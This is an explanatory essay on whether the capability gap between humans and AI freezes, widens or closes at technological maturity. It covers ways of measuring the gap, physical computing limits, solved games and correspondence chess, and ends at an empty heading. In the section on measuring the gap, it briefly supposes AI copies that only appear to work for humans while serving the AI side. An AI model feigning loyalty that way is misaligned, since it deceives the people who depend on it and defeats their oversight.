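# Whether the gap in capability between humans and AI freezes, widens or closes at technological maturity

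## What technological maturity means and how the gap is measured

Technological maturity is the state in which a civilisation has come close to the greatest productive power and control over nature that is physically possible. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has used it for more than a decade in his writing on the long-run future. AI systems already outdo people at many tasks, and their lead is growing. At maturity, when almost no new technology remains to be developed, the lead might freeze because extra intelligence brings no further gains. It might keep widening because power grows with the matter and computing hardware a side controls. Or humans might close it by enhancing their own minds or moving them onto computers. Any lasting deal between humans and AI systems depends on which of these happens, since terms that suit both sides at one balance of power may not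 suit them at another.

### Maturity and stagnation

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) uses "technology" to mean useful information that people can pass on through culture. This includes language and double-entry bookkeeping as well as the know-how for building tractors, but a particular tractor counts as physical capital. Bostrom then proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that civilisation will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give it, provided research and development do not effectively cease. He compares these capabilities to a large but finite box, and research effort to sand poured into it. Where the sand is poured determines which corner fills first, but the whole box fills if the pouring continues. On this view, funding and politics determine the order of discoveries but have little effect on which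 capabilities civilisation ends up with.

Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop even with endless effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues in other areas.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines technological maturity as productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum, so maturity doesn't require reaching the maximum itself. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom extends this control to human beings, writing that human nature becomes "entirely malleable" at maturity. This power is called autopotency, which the newsletter *New Book Summary* explains as the ability to modify ourselves and our internal states.

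Much of the later discussion of the gap depends on the distinction between knowing how to build a tractor and having one. A mature civilisation has nearly all the know-how it could have, but not all the tractors, computers or energy, so it can stop learning and still keep growing. The conjecture also concerns civilisation as a whole and does not specify who holds each technology. Bostrom says explicitly that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it. Even if human nature could be changed, most humans might choose not to change theirs, or be unable to afford it.

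Stagnation differs from maturity in that progress stops short of what is feasible. The 2013 paper counts permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity, among the existential risks. In the 2009 essay Bostrom asks what might make development level off below a "posthuman condition", which a civilisation reaches if, for instance, it has more than a trillion people, or a life expectancy above 500 years, or a large share of people whose cognitive capacities are more than two standard deviations above the present human maximum. Physical law seems to permit all of these. Difficulty would explain a plateau only if the work could not be split into individually feasible steps, and this would have to be true of biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike. A decision to stop would have to be global, last for tens of thousands of years and leave no underground movement able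 to continue the work. Enforcing it through worldwide surveillance or mind control might itself change the human condition enough to count as posthuman. Bostrom concludes that a permanent plateau is relatively unlikely, but allows that a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance could sustain one.

The argument is weaker against a late stall in technological progress than against an early one. Bostrom's posthuman threshold lies well short of maturity, and a civilisation of a trillion long-lived people could still get stuck with many possible technologies undeveloped. A complexity barrier would have to block every route past the threshold to keep humanity below it, but blocking a few important technologies would be enough to keep a posthuman civilisation from maturity. Uploading (running a working model of a particular person's brain on a computer) might be one of those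 technologies.

A constant gap is also less likely to last under stagnation than at maturity. In a stagnant world, the gap could stay the same for a thousand years and then change suddenly because somebody restarts research and discovers something that was feasible all along. Few such discoveries remain to be made near maturity.

### Three ways to measure the gap

The capability gap is the difference in what two parties can bring about. The trouble is deciding what to compare with what.

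Comparing capability *per mind*, one human against one AI system, works well for creatures with one mind per brain but less well for software. Bostrom points out that an uploaded mind could replicate in the minutes or hours it takes to copy a large program, that computing power would limit the number of copies, and that it might run thousands or millions of times faster than a brain. The same is true of AI systems. Whether a program running at a thousand times human speed counts as one mind or a thousand is largely a matter of convention.

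One can instead compare *per unit of resources*, by asking how much each side gets done with the same amount of energy, hardware or money. Or one can compare *per party*, where a party is a side in a bargain or contest together with all the tools, machines and allies that act for it. On this measure, a government with a million obedient AI systems is one party, and its abilities include theirs.

These measures can move in opposite directions. For example, a hypothetical world might have 100 humans and ten AI copies, whose only work is drawing up engineering plans. At first, each human draws up one plan a day using 1 kilowatt, and each copy draws up ten using 5 kilowatts. Years later, enhancements such as drugs and implants allow every human to draw up ten plans a day, but each human now uses 10 kilowatts. Each copy still draws up ten plans a day but uses only 2.5 kilowatts, and there are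 now a thousand copies.

| | Humans, early | AI, early | AI lead, early | Humans, late | AI, late | AI lead, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans a day per mind | 1 | 10 | 10 to 1 | 10 | 10 | none |
| Plans a day per kilowatt | 1 | 2 | 2 to 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 to 1 |
| Plans a day per party | 100 | 100 | none | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 to 1 |

Per mind, the humans have caught up completely. Per kilowatt they have fallen further behind, and as a party they have gone from equality to a tenth of the other side's output. A simple identity connects the last two rows. Write $C$ for what a party can do, $R$ for the resources it holds and $e$ for what it gets out of each unit, with subscripts $A$ for the AI side and $H$ for the human side:

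$$\frac{C_A}{C_H} = \frac{R_A}{R_H} \times \frac{e_A}{e_H}$$

In the late period the AI side has 2,500 kilowatts and the human side has 1,000, a ratio of 2.5. The AI side also gets four times as much output from each kilowatt, which gives the tenfold lead. The identity is useful only where output adds up, as when twice as many copies draw up twice as many plans. If a proof needs one mind that can hold the whole argument at once, a thousand less capable minds may never find it, and the gap per mind then matters however the resources are split.

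The per-party measure also depends on which side the AI copies are loyal to. Suppose 500 of the thousand copies work for the humans and would keep doing so when it mattered. Their 5,000 plans a day then count for the human side, which leads by 6,000 to 5,000 even though no human or AI has become more capable. If those copies only appear to work for the humans, the AI side keeps its lead.

Measuring the gap also requires choosing between a ratio and a difference. If both parties in the late period double their output, the ratio stays at ten to one while the difference grows from 9,000 plans a day to 18,000. In a contest, the ratio is usually the better measure because each side's effort counts against the other's.

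### The Elo rating

For games and other head-to-head contests a standard scale already exists. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised it for chess players. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$ (ratings here, not resources), A's expected score per game is

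$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

When a player rated 1,800 faces one rated 1,600, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Since 10 to that power is about 0.32, the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.32, or about 0.76 points a game. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. After each game, each player's rating changes by $K(S - E)$ points, where $S$ is the player's actual score, $E$ is the expected score and $K$ is a constant that the organisers choose. If $K$ is 20, a 1,600 player who beats an 1,800 player gains about 15 points.

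A difference between two Elo ratings corresponds to a ratio of strengths. If a player's strength is defined as $s = 10^{R/400}$, the formula becomes $E_A = s_A/(s_A + s_B)$, so every 400 points multiplies strength by ten. Only differences matter (adding 500 to everyone's rating changes no prediction), and a chess rating is not comparable with a rating in Go. The expected score also combines wins and draws. A score of 0.76 may mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws, in which case the weaker player never wins. A rating also reflects any help the player uses, so a human who may consult a chess program is a different player from the same human alone.

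### Where the gap stands in December 2026

Present tests mostly measure something close to the per-mind gap, and that gap is closing fast where people still lead. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent reached 2.5% in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, reached 41.3% at high effort, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The same model scored 174 on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Shortly before, the leading models had scored 166 and 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The index compares models with one another over time, so it measures the speed of AI progress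 better than AI's distance from people. In mathematics, AI is past most experts. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong author djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. AI is further behind in ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of their institute's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the institute's standards for human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two newer models and four others, and none met the standard for an employee.

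### Freeze, widen or close

The gap *freezes* if the ratio between the two sides stops changing after maturity. This can happen if each side keeps its share of resources and neither gets better at using them, so that both factors in the identity stay constant. It can also happen through saturation, the point past which more intelligence brings almost no further gain in a given task or contest. The AI side may go on getting smarter after that point, but its results barely improve. A frozen gap can still be large, such as a thousand to one.

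The gap *widens* if the ratio keeps growing and *closes* if it falls towards one, which is parity. Physical limits cap how much anyone can get from a kilowatt, so at maturity the gap would widen mainly through growth in $R_A/R_H$, the AI side's holdings relative to the human side's. Enhancement and uploading mainly improve the human mind and its efficiency, without changing who owns what. Humans could therefore reach parity per mind and remain a minor party, as the plan-drawers did above.

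Two people can disagree about whether the gap will close and both be right if one is comparing minds and the other is comparing parties. Which measure matters depends on the purpose. An employer with a fixed budget cares about output per unit of resources, while a general cares about the enemy's total force.

The same is true of an arrangement between humans and AI systems, meaning a standing division of rights, resources or authority between them. Examples include a rule that reserves a tenth of all energy for humans, a right of AI systems to own property, and a human veto over changes to the law. The energy rule is vulnerable to the per-party gap because a much stronger party could take the reserved tenth. The veto also requires humans to understand the proposed changes, which depends on the gap between human and AI minds and on whether people have tools they can trust to explain the changes.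 Either arrangement can face a commitment problem, in which a side cannot bind itself not to exploit greater power later. If both sides expect the per-party gap to widen, the weaker one has reason to worry about this from the start.

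## Physical limits on computing and where the human brain stands

Physics limits how much computing can be done with a given amount of energy or matter. The best-known limits concern heat and speed. Some are so far beyond any machine people could plausibly build that they are a poor guide to what a mature computer would do. The human brain compares very differently with these theoretical limits than with a machine engineers might actually make.

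### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 K, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts allows at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

The physicist Seth Lloyd explains the reasoning in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (*Nature*, 2000). He writes that the underlying laws of motion never destroy information, so a bit that vanishes from a computer's memory has to go somewhere. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, it becomes heat. An AND gate also loses information, because its inputs often can't be determined from its output.

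A NOT gate loses no information, because its output determines its input, so in principle it need not give off any heat. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done entirely in reversible steps like this. Landauer's bound therefore sets no minimum energy for computation itself. But real machines make errors, and correcting them requires erasing information, which always gives off some heat. The minimum energy for erasing a bit is lower in a colder machine. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of empty space, it is a hundredth of what it is at room temperature, though refrigerating a computer below the temperature of its surroundings uses more energy than it saves.

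### The fastest possible step

The speed limit comes from quantum mechanics. A system needs some minimum time to change into a state that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the one it started in. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this time is

$$\tau \ge \frac{h}{4E}$$

where $h$ is Planck's constant and $E$ is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. The proof is short. A quantum state combines several energy levels, and each level's contribution turns like a clock hand, faster the higher its energy. If level $n$ has energy $E_n$ and weight $p_n$, the overlap between the starting state and the state at time $t$ is

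$$S(t) = \sum_n p_n\, e^{-2\pi i E_n t/h}$$

The two states are fully distinct when $S$ is zero. Applying the inequality $\cos x \ge 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}(x + \sin x)$, which holds for every $x \ge 0$, to each level and then averaging gives

$$\mathrm{Re}\,S \ge 1 - \frac{4Et}{h} + \frac{2}{\pi}\,\mathrm{Im}\,S$$

When $S$ is zero its real and imaginary parts are both zero, which leaves $t \ge h/4E$.

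A system that only alternates between two states can therefore switch $4E/h$ times a second, or 6 × 10³³ times for each joule. A long computation passes through many different states, and Margolus and Levitin found that its maximum rate is half that, about 3 × 10³³ operations a second per joule. Hans-Joachim Bremermann had reached a similar limit in 1962 by combining Einstein's $E = mc^2$ with the uncertainty principle. Bremermann's limit is $mc^2/h$, or 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram.

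Most systems can't reach these speeds. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies those that can, and excludes any system whose noise is spread over all of its possible states. There is also some doubt about whether the bound applies to computing, because physicists have since described schemes, some using quantum memory, in which each elementary step takes arbitrarily little energy. If those schemes are sound, energy alone doesn't limit a computer's speed, and the limit has to come from something else, such as how much information fits into a given space.

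### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd applied these limits to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all of its mass served as energy for computing, it would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second at the two-state flipping rate. Lloyd estimates that its memory would hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

A computer operating at Lloyd's limits is not a realistic prospect. Its memory would be a plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with one error in every ten billion operations, clearing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. Lloyd warns that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach these limits.

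He also gives a figure for ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and could change it 10¹⁵ times a second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations a second, which is ten orders of magnitude lower. Even then, if just one operation in a billion erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off about 30 gigawatts of heat, the output of some thirty large power stations. The 10⁴⁰ figure is therefore also a theoretical ceiling, since a practical machine would reach its cooling limit long before.

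### How much the brain computes

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. Its neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, and signals take between a few and 100 milliseconds to travel from one part of the brain to another, according to the futurist Anders Sandberg's *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* A microprocessor completes a cycle in about a nanosecond, ten million times faster than a neuron can fire.

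Estimating how much computation all those neurons perform is much harder. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* The report measures computing power in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations on decimal-style numbers that a computer does each second. One approach is to estimate the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what people can do, for which Carlsmith finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible.

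Another approach starts from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. These estimates range from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Part of the spread comes from disagreement about how much computation the retina does. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated 10⁹ calculations a second from how it detects edges and motion, while newer neural networks that predict the retina's signals imply 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The rest comes from the choice of scaling factor, since the brain has perhaps a thousand times as many neurons as the retina but up to a million times as many synapses.

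By Landauer's bound, 20 watts at body temperature can power at most about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second, so the brain can't be doing much more than that unless its operations are reversible. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He notes that neuroscience has no consensus on this. These figures estimate how much computing power would be enough, which may be more than the minimum. Evolution may have found an inefficient method, in which case better software could match a person with far less.

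### A brain against a mature computer on 20 watts

Dividing Lloyd's 10⁵⁰ by the brain's 10¹⁵ gives an enormous ratio with very little bearing on any real contest. It is more useful to give both sides the same 20 watts and make modest assumptions about engineering. Suppose a mature computer at room temperature spends 100 times Landauer's minimum on each simple logic operation, and needs 10,000 such operations for one FLOP. Both numbers are guesses, and either could be off by a factor of ten or more. The cost per FLOP is then

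$$100 \times 10{,}000 \times 2.9 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{J} \approx 3 \times 10^{-15}\ \text{J}$$

and 20 watts buys about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is only seven times Carlsmith's central figure for the brain.

Reversible logic could do better. In Sandberg's model of such a machine, running the components at 3% of full speed cuts their heat by a factor of 1,000. A designer could then install 1,000 times as many components on the same power supply and get about 30 times as much computing in total. Assuming the reversible machine starts from the same energy cost at full speed, the comparison looks like this:

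| If the brain's work equals | Conventional mature computer, 20 W | Slow reversible computer, 20 W |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 700 times the brain | 20,000 times |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 7 times | 200 times |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 0.07 times | 2 times |

The brain's energy efficiency may be close to the best conventional engineering could achieve, or hundreds of times worse. Most of that uncertainty is about the brain. The table compares only raw computing and leaves out software, memory and data transfer speed, which Carlsmith stresses are just as important. If mature AI needs much less computation than a brain for the same work, its lead per watt is correspondingly larger.

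The machine's clearest advantage is speed, but running faster takes more power. At 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per FLOP, a mind that needs as much computing as a brain (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) to run at human speed would draw about 3 megawatts if it ran a million times faster. The same power could run a million of these minds at human speed. A very fast AI system may therefore be far ahead of a human mind but have only a small lead per unit of resources.

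### Why a planet-sized mind has trouble thinking as one

Even if computing is abundant at technological maturity, the biggest mind may not be the smartest, because signals take longer to cross a larger computer. This delay is one of the main obstacles to "Jupiter brains", planet-sized computers that would house one gigantic intellect or a whole society of software minds. Science-fiction readers and futurists have long discussed them, and Sandberg has studied their physics since the 1990s.

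No signal can cross a sphere of radius $R$ in less than $2R/c$ seconds, the time light takes. A signal crosses the human brain in between a tenth of and ten times the length of a processing cycle, so distant parts can stay roughly coordinated. Light takes 0.04 seconds to cross a sphere with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, a little smaller than the Earth. To stay as tightly coordinated as a brain, a computer of that size would have to run at around 25 cycles a second. If its components had nanosecond cycles, each would complete 40 million of them while a message crossed the sphere. A machine with nanosecond cycles can be only centimetres across if its parts need to stay coordinated.

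Larger machines are still possible. Sandberg suggests splitting them into a hierarchy, in which small groups of components are fast and tightly synchronised, and larger groups exchange messages more slowly. Such a system is more like the internet, or perhaps a civilisation, than like one person thinking. It could do an immense amount of work on problems that divide into separate parts, and its slow upper levels could still set a common direction. But most of its mass would contribute very little to a problem in which every step depends on the last.

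Cooling gets harder with size as well. The heat a sphere produces grows with its volume, but it radiates that heat from its surface. If it produces $P$ watts per cubic metre and its surface can stand a temperature $T$, the two balance at

$$R = \frac{3\sigma T^4}{P}$$

where $\sigma$ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. Even at 3,600 K, about the point at which molecular matter melts, a sphere producing as much heat per litre as a human brain could have a radius of only 2 kilometres. At 100 watts per cubic centimetre, roughly in line with present processors, the limit is 29 centimetres. Pumped coolants and large external radiators relax this, at the price of filling space with pipes. Wiring takes up room too. In Zeus, a design from Sandberg's 1999 paper on Jupiter brains, a 9,000-kilometre sphere has all its processors and memory in an outer layer 1.35 kilometres thick, and the interior consists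 of optical communication links.

These obstacles apply to a single mind much more than to a party, which can spread its matter over many separate machines, each small enough to think quickly and stay cool. Dividing the energy this way doesn't lower the theoretical speed limit, because Margolus and Levitin show that the top speeds of separate systems add up to the top speed for their combined energy. Physics therefore limits how much computing a party gets from each kilogram and joule, but not how many of them it holds. Humans can also own mature computers, so their side isn't limited to the brain's efficiency. None of this settles how much power a party gains from extra resources.

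### Does technology have an end?

All this assumes that technology has a limit. The economist Robin Hanson argues that it does. In a passage from his book *The Age of Em* that appears in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, he calculates that another million years of growth at the last century's rate would multiply the economy by 10³⁰⁰⁰. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* reproduces his earlier calculation that a world economy doubling every fifteen years would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years. The galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support 10¹³⁰ times today's entire economy. Energy would run short sooner. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky cites an estimate that growth of 2.3% a year would raise humanity's energy use to the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years,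 and he also expects new insights and innovations to run out.

Hanson accepts that the number of possible designs is effectively infinite, but he claims that useful improvements among them become astronomically rare, first for physical devices and somewhat later for art and entertainment.

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, takes the opposite view in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. In an extract that appears in The Marginalian's *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that progress is unbounded. It needs the right conditions to begin, but it does not have to end in catastrophe or completion. The reviewer in Physics Today's *The Beginning of Infinity* identifies the book's theme as the belief that reason, in its search for explanations, can solve problems without limit. In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*,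 the science writer John Horgan called Deutsch's hope an example of delusional thinking.

Both men could be right, because Deutsch is mainly talking about understanding and Hanson about useful output. Mathematicians might prove new theorems forever without anyone getting more work out of a joule. Hanson's numbers are very strong evidence that exponential growth must stop, but they don't show that discovery must, since a civilisation could keep making useful discoveries at a slow, steady rate without ever reaching a limit set by the number of atoms in the galaxy. His argument that discovery will also run out relies on a judgement about how designs are distributed, and he makes an explicit exception in case we have greatly misunderstood physical law. New physics is also the most likely way for Deutsch's view to matter here, since it could raise ceilings that look fixed today.

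Bostrom's definition of technological maturity allows for occasional minor discoveries. If major discoveries kept arriving, the gap between humans and AI systems would be much less settled, because whichever side made them first could repeatedly pull ahead, even if neither acquired more matter.

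## Games in which extra skill no longer wins

A party can keep adding computing power after its technology stops improving, but it may gain nothing from the extra power. Board games are the clearest case because some have a known limit. That limit is perfect play, which no opponent, however capable, can improve on. Computer scientists have worked out perfect play for several games and measured how AI systems approach it as they get more computing power.

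### What it means to solve a game

Checkers and Othello involve no dice and no hidden cards, so every position has a fixed result if both sides play perfectly. A computer can find that result by working backwards from the end of the game. If a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1 for the player whose turn it is, the value of a position $s$ is

$$V(s) = \max_a \,[-V(s_a)]$$

where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. A position is a win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won one.

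Most games have too many positions for anyone to solve every one, so researchers distinguish degrees of solution. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) describes three. An ultra-weak solution gives the result of perfect play from the starting position but no method for achieving it. In Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, mathematicians know that the first player can always win, but on large boards nobody knows how. A weak solution adds a strategy that secures the result from the starting position. A strong solution gives the result of perfect play from every position that can arise, so a player can rely on it even after a mistake.

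Checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Schaeffer's team proved this with a computation that began in 1989. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but the team could skip most of them, because proving that one side can avoid losing takes only one good reply to each opposing move. Working backwards, they found the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, and they searched forwards from the opening through roughly 10¹⁴ more until every line they needed reached one of those positions. Their program, Chinook, now never loses. Marion Tinsley, the greatest human player, lost only three times between 1950 and 1991. In Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*, Schaeffer says nobody alive can beat the full program, though a person who played a perfect game could draw.

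Othello is far larger, with about 10²⁸ positions. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports a weak solution, in which perfect play by both sides also leads to a draw. A supercomputer cluster solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and the search covered about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in all.

An unbeatable player may still miss chances to win. Takizawa warns that his program is not guaranteed to exploit an opponent's blunder. The same problem affects Nine Men's Morris, a board game that has been strongly solved and is a draw under perfect play. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (Gévay and Danner, 2014) reports that a program relying only on the strong solution draws many games even against novices. It treats all drawn positions as equal, including those where it is one mistake from losing and its opponent is comfortable. Gévay and Danner's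 own program is better at steering towards drawn positions that a fallible opponent is likely to lose. So extra skill can still help an unbeatable player win, but only against opponents who make mistakes.

Perfect play by both sides leads to a draw only if the starting position is balanced, as it is in checkers and Othello. In Connect Four, a first player who plays perfectly wins, however skilled the opponent is. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, computed a complete table of results for the game in 47 hours on a single processor core. The table takes up 89.6 gigabytes. The first player wins by starting in the centre, though against the best defence the win comes only with the 41st disc on a board that holds 42.

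### How AI systems approach perfect play

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied AI systems as they near this limit. He used AlphaZero, in which a neural network learns a game entirely by playing against itself. At each turn, the program looks ahead through possible moves with the network's guidance and finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Training then teaches the network to choose those moves directly, and the cycle repeats.

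Jones trained about 200 models to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had a single neuron and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training and had them play about 700 million games. Each pair of opponents played 1,024 games, and each opponent played half of them with each colour. He anchored the Elo scale by setting the rating of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, to zero.

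The best results followed the same curve on every board. With very little training compute, the models played no better than random. The best rating then rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute until it levelled off at zero, where the top models broke even with MoHex. Hex has no draws and the first player can always win, so two perfect players who take turns going first each win half their games.

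A bigger board leaves more room for skill. Each step up in board size added about 500 points to the gap between random and perfect play, and multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. On the 9×9 board, training a player to perfect play took just under three hours on one graphics card. If the trend continued to a 19×19 board, the same card would need roughly 100,000 years. A game can therefore have a maximum skill level that no player comes near.

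Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same pattern in Connect Four and in Pentago, a game in which players try to get five in a row and rotate a quarter of the board at the end of each turn. They trained AlphaZero networks of different sizes, repeated each training run six times, and rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. Ratings again rose by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in compute, then levelled off.

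The largest Connect Four agents came within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver. A player with a 10-point Elo lead can expect to score about 51.4 to 48.6 over a hundred games, so a rival with unlimited compute could expect to beat these agents by less than three games' worth of points. The evidence for Pentago is slightly weaker because the benchmark player was only close to perfect. That player was the best trained agent, given ten times the usual search, and for the first 17 moves it could choose only moves that a solver had found to be optimal.

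Below the ceiling, compute matters a great deal. Neumann and Gros show that a straight line in Elo corresponds to a power law in playing strength. If players $i$ and $j$ have training compute $C_i$ and $C_j$, player $i$'s expected score is

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + (C_j/C_i)^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is the Elo gain per tenfold compute divided by 400. It came out at 0.55 for both Connect Four and Pentago, which means a gain of 220 points. From Jones's data, Neumann and Gros calculated an exponent of about 1.3 for Hex. They don't know why it is so much higher, but suggest that the type of game or the design of the networks may be responsible. The formula gives these expected scores for the side with more compute:

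| Compute advantage | Hex (exponent 1.3) | Connect Four and Pentago (exponent 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 71% | 59% |
| 10 times | 95% | 78% |
| 100 times | 99.7% | 93% |

Jones gives a rougher rule for Hex, that a player with twice the compute wins two thirds of the time, which implies an exponent of exactly 1. He notes that the odds are the same in a simple contest where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins, though he says this may be a coincidence. It is unclear whether such exponents apply to contests in general. Even in these games, they apply only while extra compute still improves play. Once both players reach the ceiling, each scores about half, whatever the ratio of their compute.

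A curve can also stop rising for reasons unrelated to perfect play. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained agents on checkers and on Oware, a game in which players move seeds between pits. In both games, the largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones. They then trained new Oware agents with different settings, and these reached higher ratings, so the downturn came from a failure of training. The Hex and Connect Four results are convincing because they include a comparison with a perfect player. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, also compare their own agents with a perfect player where they can.

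Boige and colleagues also found a case where extra search helped very little. Their program looks only one move ahead, and in Connect Four it runs its network at most seven times per move. Against an AlphaZero agent that runs its network 512 times per move, it scored −0.09 on a scale from −1 (losing every game) to +1 (winning every game). It won at 7×7 Hex, scoring 0.38, but in the larger games of Othello and 9×9 Go the same approach lost to an AlphaZero program with a deeper search. The programs had learned in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra search, but the results fit the idea that it matters less in small games.

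An agent can achieve near-perfect match results without understanding the game perfectly. When Neumann and Gros gave their Connect Four agents positions from randomly played games, even the largest agent's choices were far from the solver's. The agents had learned the positions that good players reach. A player who could force the game into unfamiliar positions might still gain an advantage, although the solver barely managed to in their tests.

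### Correspondence chess

Chess has too many positions for anyone to have solved it, but people have played it with computer help for decades. In correspondence chess, players send their moves over the internet or by post, and a game can last for years. The International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use chess programs. Edwards (2023) writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that most players can afford powerful hardware, and that strong events now regularly end without a single win. He won the 32nd world championship himself with two wins, one of them due to a clerical error.

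The American correspondence league CCLA has tabulated the results of the first 32 world championship finals. The last row of the table below comes from Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025).

| Final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 43% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 36% |
| 20th | 2004–11 | 68% |
| 25th | 2009–13 | 75% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 93% |
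| 32nd | 2020–22 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 93% |

The timing suggests engines caused most of the rise. From the third final to the 15th, the share of draws stayed between 36% and 49%. Edwards recalls that in 1996 the engines available to the public were still too weak to influence play much. The share then passed half in the 16th final and kept climbing. It dipped in the 32nd because the player who finished last lost 13 of his 16 games.

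The 33rd World Correspondence Chess Championship final ended in August 2025 after nearly three years. Of its 136 games, 126 were draws. Ten players won the other ten games because their opponent, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died before finishing them. Those players drew all their other games and shared the title. Dronov's other six opponents had evidently already drawn with him, so they missed the title only because their games against him ended before he died.

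So many draws don't prove that these players have reached perfect play or that chess is a draw, though both may be true. Two players with similar engines are likely to miss the same mistakes, and a mistake that both miss goes unpunished. Edwards describes beating the reigning Russian correspondence champion in 2017 with a new move whose strength both humans and engines had missed. Around that time about nine in ten games in the world final were draws, yet there were still wins to find in high-level correspondence chess. Edwards thinks newer engines have made such discoveries much rarer, and that the main hope left for humans is to manoeuvre slowly towards a goal too distant for the engines to detect.

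A correspondence player and their engine are a single party, and the engine now supplies most of the skill, so players of unequal ability can draw with each other if their engines are equally good. The finals are only indirect evidence for this, because finalists have to qualify and presumably all play well. Players' own ability still has some value. CCLA counts 13 upsets in the first final and none in the 32nd. If an upset means a win by the lower-rated player, the few decisive games in the 32nd still went to the favourites. Permission to use an engine also doesn't guarantee a draw, as the player who lost 13 games shows.

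### Winning without a queen

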